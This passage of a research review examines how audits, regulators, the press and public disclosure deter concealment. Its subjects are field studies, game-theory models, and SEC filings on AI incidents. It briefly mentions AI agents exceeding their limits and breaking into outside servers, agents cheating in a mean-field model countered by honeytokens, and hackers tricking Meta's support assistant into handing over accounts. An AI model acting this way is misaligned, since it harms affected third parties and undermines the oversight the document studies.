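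### Watching developers or watching regulators

Adding a regulator may not help if the regulator has no reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who can either enforce the rules, at a cost, or do nothing. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Doing nothing is therefore always cheaper for them, however large the fine for unsafe developers.

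Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers works only for a while. Once developers act safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe development returns.

A better remedy was for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator overseeing safe developers earns 3.5 by enforcing the rules and nothing by neglecting them. The model can then reach a state with trusting users, real enforcement and safe products. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses money by enforcing the rules, and the remedy fails. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible because regulators compete with AI companies for the same hardware and experts. They also assume that users know which regulators are effective.

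*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators as a source of that knowledge. These are journalists and other opinion leaders who can investigate either developers or regulators. An investigation costs k and always finds the truth, while a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability w. A correct recommendation brings a reputational gain r, and a wrong one brings a loss l. If users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when w(r + l) > k. For example, if commentators who don't investigate are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, investigating is worthwhile only when r + l is more than 10.

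The table shows what a developer earns when commentators investigate and users follow their advice. Adoption is worth 4, safety costs 0.5 and the fine is 1.5.

| Developer and regulator | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, regulator enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe, regulator does nothing | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe, regulator enforces | 0 | 2.5 |
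| Unsafe, regulator does nothing | 0 | 0 |

When commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products, so safety is developers' better choice whatever the regulator does, and regulators stop enforcing the rules. Investigating regulators makes safety the better choice only if enforcement is affordable, as in the earlier model, the regulator enforces the rules, and the fine is larger than the cost of safety. Commentators therefore do more good by investigating developers where regulators are weak or regulation is expensive. Where enforcement is cheap, investigating regulators can also lead to safe products, and it keeps regulators with real powers enforcing the rules.

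### Paying auditors when nobody knows which ones are good

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that wants thorough auditors but can't distinguish them from careless ones. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and loses 1 unit of payoff for each company it audits. A careless auditor catches none and breaks even. Companies see how thorough their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Paying every auditor the same subsidy changes nothing, because careless auditors still earn more than thorough ones.

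Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies act safely when they face a thorough auditor, so that auditor catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses 1. Auditors then learn to be careless, and companies become unsafe again.

The arrangement that worked was to pay every auditor and take the money back from those that missed unsafe behavior. Without the payment, a thorough auditor whose client behaves loses 1, so the payment only has to exceed that amount. With a payment of 1.2, that auditor ends up with 0.2, while a careless one whose client misbehaves ends up with nothing. The system became unstable when bounties made up 20% of the incentive. The scheme also worked less well with ten AI companies than with fifty, which is a concern because there are few frontier developers.

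Journalists may be closer to bounty hunters than to the commentators in the Balabanova model, who gain as much by correctly calling a developer safe as by exposing an unsafe one. A reporter who spends three months investigating a developer and finds nothing usually has no story. If deterrence works, reporters will have less to find, and their editors may move them to other subjects.

The government can take money back from careless auditors only if it learns what they missed. Bova and colleagues say that it must monitor AI incidents itself, and in their model it always finds out. If it instead finds out with probability d, a careless auditor keeps the payment the rest of the time, and auditors gain from being thorough only if d times the payment is more than 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover 83% of the misses. If it discovered 20%, the payment would have to exceed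 5. A developer that hides its incidents therefore also helps the auditors who overlooked them keep their payments.

### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also ran these games with language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, in place of equations. Each model received a description of its role, the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices, and a single decision to make. As the theory predicted, commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and regulators did nothing when commentators were watching developers. But regulators mostly did nothing even when commentators were watching the regulators, which the theory had not predicted.

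Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had the same two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game with users, developers and regulators. Overall, the models were less trusting and cooperative than the theory predicted. In single-round games, the main remedy, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation, made GPT-4o more trusting and Mistral Large less so. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

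A finding that reverses when the model changes is better evidence about the models than about oversight. Both models are also long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the oversight games with current ones. The closest newer study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players are each tempted to betray the other and there is no overseer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested, whereas an older OpenAI model had come last in an earlier study of a different game, behind Anthropic's and Google's. The 2025 simulations are therefore a poor guide to how current models would play these roles, let alone how real companies would act.

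### What happens when the developer controls the evidence

All of these models are about whether developers will build unsafe products, which is a different decision from whether to hide an incident. A careful developer can still have an incident and be tempted to keep quiet about it, but in the models safe developers have nothing to hide.

The models also set the watcher's accuracy in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the developer lets anyone see. This assumption is reasonable for the opening example in Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' paper, Google's AI search feature suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient, because any user could see and share that mistake. It is less reasonable for an internal evaluation, because even the best audits that Brundage and colleagues considered feasible depended partly on the company's honesty.

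The media model can still show what happens if withheld evidence lowers q. The table below uses the same values as before: b is 0.4, and users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for reliable media.

| Accuracy q | Safety must cost less than | Users who must follow reliable media if safety costs 0.1 | Share of safe developers at which reliable media are worth paying for |
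|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 31% | 30–88% |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 42% | 44–82% |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 63% | 56–75% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | Not achievable | 66–67% |

As the media's accuracy falls, more users have to follow reliable media to keep developers acting safely, but fewer have a reason to. At an accuracy of 0.6, the media are still better than a coin flip, but hardly anyone would pay for them.

Withholding evidence would probably make the media less accurate about unsafe developers than about safe ones, because a safe developer has good reason to open its logs. If the media still clear 90% of safe developers but catch only 50% of unsafe ones, and all users follow the media, a safe developer earns 0.36 − c and an unsafe one earns 0.2. The cost of safety, c, must then be below 0.16 for developers to prefer it, which is half the original limit. If hiding the evidence costs the unsafe developer 0.05,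 the limit rises to 0.21. In this example, raising the cost of concealment therefore encourages safety as much as lowering the cost of safety by the same amount.

Commentators in the Balabanova model might also stop investigating if their investigations could fail. With a reputational gain and loss of 1 each and an investigation cost of 0.5, they would stop once accuracy fell below 75%. Developers would still prefer safety at any accuracy above about 56%, so commentators could give up while their work was still enough to deter developers.

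Some predictions don't depend on q. Regulators still have no reason to enforce rules if their funding arrives regardless, and bounties still fail to keep thorough auditors in business. Complacency may get worse, because a year without reported incidents can result from either safety or successful concealment. The prediction that the press can replace a regulator holds up worst, because it relies on investigations that reach the truth. Press scrutiny of regulators may hold up better, because inspections and fines often leave public records that developers don't control.

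Newer models don't appear to cover developers hiding incidents either. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the Hugging Face incident, but its players are the AI agents. It examines what would deter them from cheating, such as honeytokens, which are false data planted in a database to alert defenders when an attacker uses them. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) includes regulators, companies and users, but the companies choose whether to generate true or false information. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor checks whether a company has complied with requests to remove people's data from an AI model. The auditor already knows the relevant facts about the model, whereas a developer concealing an incident would try to keep such facts from the auditor.

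The closest model is in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), where one party justifies a proposed action and another may audit the justification. The first party gains V if a misleading justification succeeds and loses L if the audit exposes it. If misleading takes no more effort than being honest, it has no expected gain once the detection probability reaches V/(V + L), which has the same form as the disclosure threshold. If it takes extra effort equivalent to K, the threshold falls to (V − K)/(V + L). (The paper's formula gives K the opposite sign, which doesn't follow from its payoffs.) But detection in this model depends on how intensively the auditor checks, and the audited party can't make it less likely by removing evidence first.

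## Have audits and public exposure made companies more honest in practice?

In the game-theory models, a watcher finds the truth with a fixed probability. Field studies in other industries show what happens when watchers have clients to please and officials to persuade. Most of these studies measure conduct, such as how much a factory pollutes. Few measure honest reporting, because that requires a second source to check the report against. Better conduct doesn't always mean more honest reporting, or the reverse, since a factory might pollute less and still lie about its remaining pollution, or report truthfully and pollute as before.

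### Auditors who no longer depended on the plants

The best evidence on honest reporting comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

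Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit arrangement at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could not choose its auditor or withhold the fee. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

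The engineers exposed false readings by repeating the auditors' measurements. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet. Late in the second year, they also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know their readings might be checked.

The legal limit for airborne particles, for example, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At plants under the old system, auditors reported 93% of readings within the limit, including 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

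Honest readings can also cluster just under a limit, if plants clean up only as much as they have to or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the engineers would have found the same cluster as the auditors, and they did not. They also found more very low readings than the auditors did, perhaps because making up a reading just under the limit is cheaper than taking a real one.

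Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

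The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this drop, and limiting the influence of their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for pollution below 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution at plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

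The bonus also avoided a problem in Bova's auditing model, in which bounties for catching offenders stop once everyone complies. An auditor in Gujarat earned the bonus by matching the engineers' reading, however much the plant polluted.

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Unchecked auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable if plants chose their auditors. Paying AI auditors from a central fund may therefore achieve little if nobody repeats any of their work.

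The reform also did little about plants that filed no report. In each year, 30% of treated plants filed nothing, compared with 26% of the other plants in the first year and 36% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of these plants had closed or said that the rules didn't apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were choosing not to file. The experiment made auditors more truthful, which is easier than making a company come forward. An AI developer that knows of an incident nobody else has noticed faces a choice like that of a plant deciding whether to file.

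### When a regulator names the offender

Publicity can matter even when inspections are rare. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered in 2016. In 2009, OSHA adopted a standard policy of sending press releases to local newspapers and the trade press if the penalties for violations found in an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. It didn't tell employers about the cutoff.

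*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves by comparing workplaces that received similar fines, only some of which were announced in a press release. For example, a workplace fined $41,000 gets a press release and one fined $39,000 does not, but the two are probably otherwise similar. The sample was 150,000 inspections, according to *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian institute.

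After OSHA named a workplace in a press release, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. In Johnson's 2017 draft, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of the named one. In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The draft gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40, so the number of inspections is less certain than the direction of the effect.

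Workers seem to be part of the explanation. According to the draft, employers improved after a press release only in places where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff were unionized. Workers who learn about a hazard can quit, or ask for safer conditions or higher pay, and employers take this more seriously when workers have bargaining power. The decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect, according to the American Economic Association's article on the research.

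These results concern employers' conduct. OSHA's inspectors recorded the violations on site, so an employer couldn't improve its score by filing a more favorable report. The injury result relies on inspections that OSHA opened after deaths and other very serious accidents, which are hard to conceal. Johnson did not measure whether employers became more candid about lesser injuries that no inspector saw.

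Every OSHA press release also followed an inspection. The agency had the legal power to enter workplaces, and publicity spread the effect of what its inspectors found. A journalist who wants to expose an AI developer first has to obtain information to publish.

### Complaining in public and in private

In China, the authorities already had evidence of pollution violations and often didn't act on it. Automatic meters record emissions every hour at 24,620 plants that produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions, and the readings are published online. Even so, more than a third of these plants broke a pollution standard in 2019.

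In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of complaining about plants' violations. They first divided the plants randomly into groups. From May to December 2020, students checked the previous day's readings for violations, and volunteers filed 2,941 complaints. About one-seventh of the plants received no complaints, even when they had violations. For about five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately to the local regulator, the plant or both. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the regulator.

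| | No complaints | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants breaking a standard on an average day | 0.94% | about 0.71% | about 0.36% |
| Fall in violations | – | 24% | 62% |
| Fall in sulfur dioxide concentration | – | Too small to be sure of | 12.2% |

Public complaints also lowered a standard measure of organic water pollution by 3.7%. They worked mainly on plants that had broken the rules shortly before the experiment and so had the most room to improve.

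Regulators' own websites already showed the pollution reported in the complaints, so the effect must have come from pressure to act. To test this, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged less than one like or share. Regulators replied to the promoted posts about 40% more often and documented on-site investigations over 60% more often. Buntaine and colleagues attribute this to officials' fear that visible anger could turn into protest and damage their careers. Telling officials that the complaint would go to a higher level of government had no measurable effect.

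The meters had already detected the violations, and public complaints made it more likely that someone would act on them. This is a better result for advocacy groups than you would expect from the earlier arithmetic, because campaigners who find no new evidence may still get a regulator to act, but only if the regulator already has evidence.

To check whether regulators responded to the complaints by neglecting other plants, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Violations among the remaining plants were no higher in the cities with more complaints.

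This experiment also comes closest to testing whether pressure leads companies to tamper with their records. Buntaine and colleagues looked for days when a meter was missing more than four hours of data, and for readings below a tenth of the plant's yearly average. Neither became more common among plants facing complaints. City air monitors, which the plants can't influence, also registered about 3.5% less sulfur dioxide where more plants were subject to complaints, though the estimate is imprecise.

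Tampering would have been difficult. According to an earlier version of the paper (Buntaine and colleagues, 2022), a contractor chosen by the environment ministry installs each meter, and cameras monitor it around the clock. Software searches the data for anomalies, and inspectors visit at least once a month. The absence of extra tampering therefore supports Sanchirico's advice to make avoidance less productive, but we can't infer from it how plants would have reacted to the same complaints if they had kept their own records.

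Even these records needed people to interpret them. The raw data showed 12,596 apparent violations, but the students confirmed only 5,366, because meters often keep running after production stops and can then give abnormally high readings. An outside body that automatically received an AI developer's logs would need staff who could tell real incidents from harmless oddities, or it would make false accusations.

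### Reporting the small problems and leaving out the large ones

A company can mislead readers while publishing only true statements, a practice researchers call selective disclosure. Suppose a chemical producer accurately reports its paper use, office electricity and business travel, but not the solvents it releases into a river. Readers may conclude that the company is unusually open.

In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied selective disclosure from 2004 to 2007 among 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries. Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms of openness.

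Unlike the OSHA study, this one is about what companies reveal. It is also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because nobody assigned scrutiny at random. A country with active campaigners may also have stricter courts or more demanding investors, either of which could also make companies more candid. A company can also become less selective by adding serious problems to its report or by dropping trivial ones, but only adding serious problems gives the public new information.

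People can call a disclosure selective only if they have some idea of what is missing. Outsiders can roughly estimate a cement company's emissions from what it produces and how much, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often a developer's agents exceeded their limits last year.

### Public audits of algorithms

The clearest before-and-after evidence from AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The Gender Shades audit tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and all three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on these companies and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

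| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, and all three did better in the second audit than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This is consistent with public exposure having worked, but it was not an experiment. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier scores, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The audit covered only five companies, all chosen by the auditors. If being named made the difference, exposure here affected fewer companies than OSHA's press releases, which changed workplaces they didn't mention.

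The researchers could use their own photographs to test how well the products worked, but the audit didn't measure whether the companies became more open about their failures. A good score can also make a company look better than it is. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method from a civil liberties organization. The claim didn't address the legal actions the company faced over how it had collected people's photographs.

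Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants.

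Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The student investigators couldn't tell which, just as outsiders can't tell why an AI developer has reported no safety incidents.

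The published audits also looked good, with nearly all reporting impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it picks 20% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8, the level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with bad results could also have decided, after seeing them, that the law didn't apply.

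The law was also weakly enforced. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As in Gujarat, a second review by a different party produced different results, although the auditors, like the agency, couldn't always tell whether the law applied.

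A law on AI incidents could fail in the same way if it let developers decide what counts as reportable. Under such a law, OpenAI itself might have decided whether it had to report the German wiki episode.

### Can anyone measure an AI incident a second time?

Engineers in Gujarat could check the auditors' work because a chimney that was polluting too much would often still be doing so ten days later. An AI incident may not recur when the same agent is run on the same task, because the agent's behavior varies between runs and the developer may have changed the model since. A second auditor therefore has to rely on the record of the incident, and reading the same log as the first auditor adds little if the log is incomplete.

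The other studies also relied on something that the company couldn't easily control, and the equivalents for AI are uneven.

| Setting | What outsiders relied on | Nearest equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | A fresh sample from the same outlet | The server log of a website that the agents entered |
| US workplaces | An inspector's visit | A visit to read logs and question staff, with legal power or the developer's consent |
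| China | Protected meters that publish hourly | Tamper-evident logs that go to an outside body as the agents work |
| Face analysis | The researchers' own photographs | Outside tests of a released model |

The evidence from face analysis carries over best, but only to released products and not to internal evaluations.

For incidents that spread beyond the developer's systems, someone could attempt a rough version of the Gujarat comparison. Suppose website owners use their own logs to identify 20 intrusions by one developer's agents, and the developer knew about all of them but disclosed only 12. That 40% withholding rate would be the closest equivalent yet to the 29% of readings that Gujarat's auditors falsified. It would not cover incidents that stayed inside a sandbox, and a developer might be more honest about events it knows others can see.

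Another approach is for the person paying for the monitoring to secretly change a condition and check whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, but they considered their repeat readings a good substitute because pollution varies by itself. AI incidents offer no such substitute, so planting a test might be more useful here. With the agreement of a few people at the developer, an outside body could stage a harmless breach during an internal evaluation and see whether it reached the incident report. This would test whether staff notice problems and pass them on. If senior managers knew about the exercise, it couldn't show whether they would conceal a real incident.

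The market for auditors is different too. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment's sample each year, and an auditor needed only about a day at a plant for each visit. Few organizations can examine a frontier developer, and learning how its systems work takes much longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know the client takes a lot of work. They add that an auditor's reputation can matter more in a market with few firms, but that recent US history suggests reputation doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

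It is also unclear who would fill the role of the workers in the OSHA study or the nervous officials in China. Skilled AI researchers may have more bargaining power than most factory workers because they can often find another job, but they would have to hear about the incident and care about it. A regulator would need the staff and legal powers to investigate before it could respond as the Chinese regulators did. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, food and health care, and found that all of them had some way to obtain otherwise confidential information, which outside auditors of AI have generally lacked.

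There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, which compared hundreds of plants. But each developer runs a very large number of evaluations. An outside body with access to protected logs could examine a random sample of these runs, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and publish how often the developer's account matched what it found.

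## How many AI incidents do companies disclose, and how many stay hidden?

Nobody outside the developers appears to sample evaluation runs in this way yet, so most counts of AI incidents start from news reports. Better counts would help deter concealment. In the earlier example of 100 developers, the chance that a silent company was hiding something rose from 22% to 86% once outsiders learned that incidents were common.

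### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the researcher Sean McGregor began in 2018, collects alleged cases of AI systems harming or nearly harming people, property or the environment. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories about such events. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AIID listed 1,460 incidents when the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These counts aren't directly comparable because the two define incidents slightly differently, the OECD monitor also picks up articles about general patterns, and the AIID sometimes lists several related events under one title.

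Both depend on press coverage, so they leave out failures that engineers fixed without telling anyone. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that this has largely not happened, partly because a company's detailed account of a harm could become evidence against it in court. Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints without calling them incidents, so even the developer may have no list of incidents to compare with the public one.

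### Tracing 307 incidents into company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual reports, quarterly reports and reports on major events with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked whether publicly known AI incidents appeared in these filings.

The study started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 that could be matched to a US-listed domestic company. It excluded 400 because the organization couldn't be identified with enough confidence, 398 because the record named no particular organization, 243 because the company was private, and 41 because the company was foreign or delisted. The remaining incidents involved 21 companies, with more than three-quarters at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

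For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months and recorded the most specific mention.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Generic language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

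Two of the four specific disclosures involved large sums. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. All seven incidents in the first two rows involved Zillow, General Motors, Meta or Tesla. Alphabet had 86 incidents in the sample and Microsoft had 35, but neither had a specific or legal disclosure.

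The legal category is not very reliable, because a second person who classified the same three cases put each in a different category. The search seems more reliable, because Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no specific or legal disclosure that they had missed.

The 278 generic matches can't show that a company was responding to an incident, or that it chose vague wording to avoid mentioning one. If a car's driver-assistance system caused a crash, a filing that discussed either the risks of driver assistance or physical safety would count as a match. Only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't check whether the language was already in the filings before the incident.

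### Which risks do companies warn about?

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared company filings from before and after each AI incident. They compiled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and used language models to sort both the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. The main model's labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they had suitable filings from both before and after.

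The paper calls an incident "missed" if the company disclosed that type of risk neither in the filings in force at the time nor in its next regular filing. Half of the incidents (950) were missed. For another 845, the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. For 99 it did so only afterwards, and for seven only before.

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show the difference between a disclosed risk and an undisclosed one. Alphabet had already warned in its filings that its AI could produce harmful content when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

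Companies most often missed incidents that harmed society in general. They never disclosed the relevant risk for any of the 65 cases of damage to the information ecosystem. They also missed 62 of 64 disinformation and surveillance incidents and 38 of 40 that concentrated power, but only 33% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms spread across the public seldom give any one person a claim against the company, so they may never become a financial risk. If so, the same may be true of near misses that injure no one.

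Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, and eight companies account for 87% of those whose risk type appeared in the company's disclosures after the incident. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so in only 8 of 150. In 2018 a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, but Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after the incident.

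Companies did not disclose the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents in 2022, but only 26% in the first six months of 2026. This fall is weak evidence of growing openness, because the number of such incidents stayed at about 25 to 35 per quarter, while the number whose type of risk companies did disclose rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70. Many companies began warning about AI at around the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company started disclosing a type of risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year.

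Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1%) led companies to revise their warnings to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Companies reported 33 incidents (1.7%) in their own filings.

### Why one study finds 2% and the other 50%

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta's previous annual report had already warned about security flaws in its AI systems. Its next quarterly report extended the warning to AI agents but didn't acknowledge that such a flaw had already caused harm. Allmendinger and colleagues count the incident as disclosed because they check whether a report mentions the type of risk. Under Chincholikar and Chawla's rules, the report would count as generic language because it doesn't identify the event.

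The share of incidents that companies "disclosed" therefore depends on how closely a filing has to match.

| What a filing had to contain, at a minimum | Share of incidents | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 1.3% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The incident itself | 1.7% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| A related legal consequence | 2.3% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The same kind of technology and the same kind of harm | 30% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
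| The same type of AI risk | 50% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| Any harm from AI | 74% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| The same kind of technology or the same kind of harm | 93% | Chincholikar and Chawla |

The two studies get nearly the same results when they look for the same thing, but both used the AI Incident Database (AIID), so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The top rows matter most for deterrence, because the owner of a breached server wouldn't know to change the passwords from a warning that AI agents may behave unexpectedly.

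Even the top rows don't measure concealment, because every incident in both studies was already public. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't search press releases or company websites, where a company may have discussed an incident.

A company that leaves an incident out of a filing hasn't necessarily broken the law, either. Securities law requires companies to disclose "material" information, which means information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If an AI agent broke into a charity's server and caused $50,000 of damage, the charity would want to know, but the sum would be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

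Both studies also exclude private companies, a serious gap for anyone interested in frontier developers. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

The larger gap is the incidents that never became public. Companies disclosed none of these, so including them would increase only the undisclosed count. We need a way to estimate how many there are even though nobody has reported them.

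### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

Corporate fraud poses the same problem, and the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how much of it stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and investors betting against their shares were looking for them too.

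*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny of former Andersen clients could expose the misconduct but not deter it.

Suppose a share F of companies in both groups were committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny exposes a share d of frauds. Investigators would then catch F × d of the ordinary companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, investigators would catch F of those. Dividing one by the other removes F:

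d = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

If investigators caught 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients, for example, d would be one-third. That is also the best estimate from the real data, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. For every fraud that came to light in normal times, about two stayed hidden. The estimates for the four separate measures of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. (The measures include alleged frauds that companies settled out of court and corrections to accounts, so not every case was a proven fraud.)

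The calculation assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed all the frauds at former Andersen clients, and that those companies were no more likely than others to commit fraud. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the true detection rate would be lower, at about 27%. If those companies had been twice as likely as others to commit fraud, the true rate would be higher, at about 67%.

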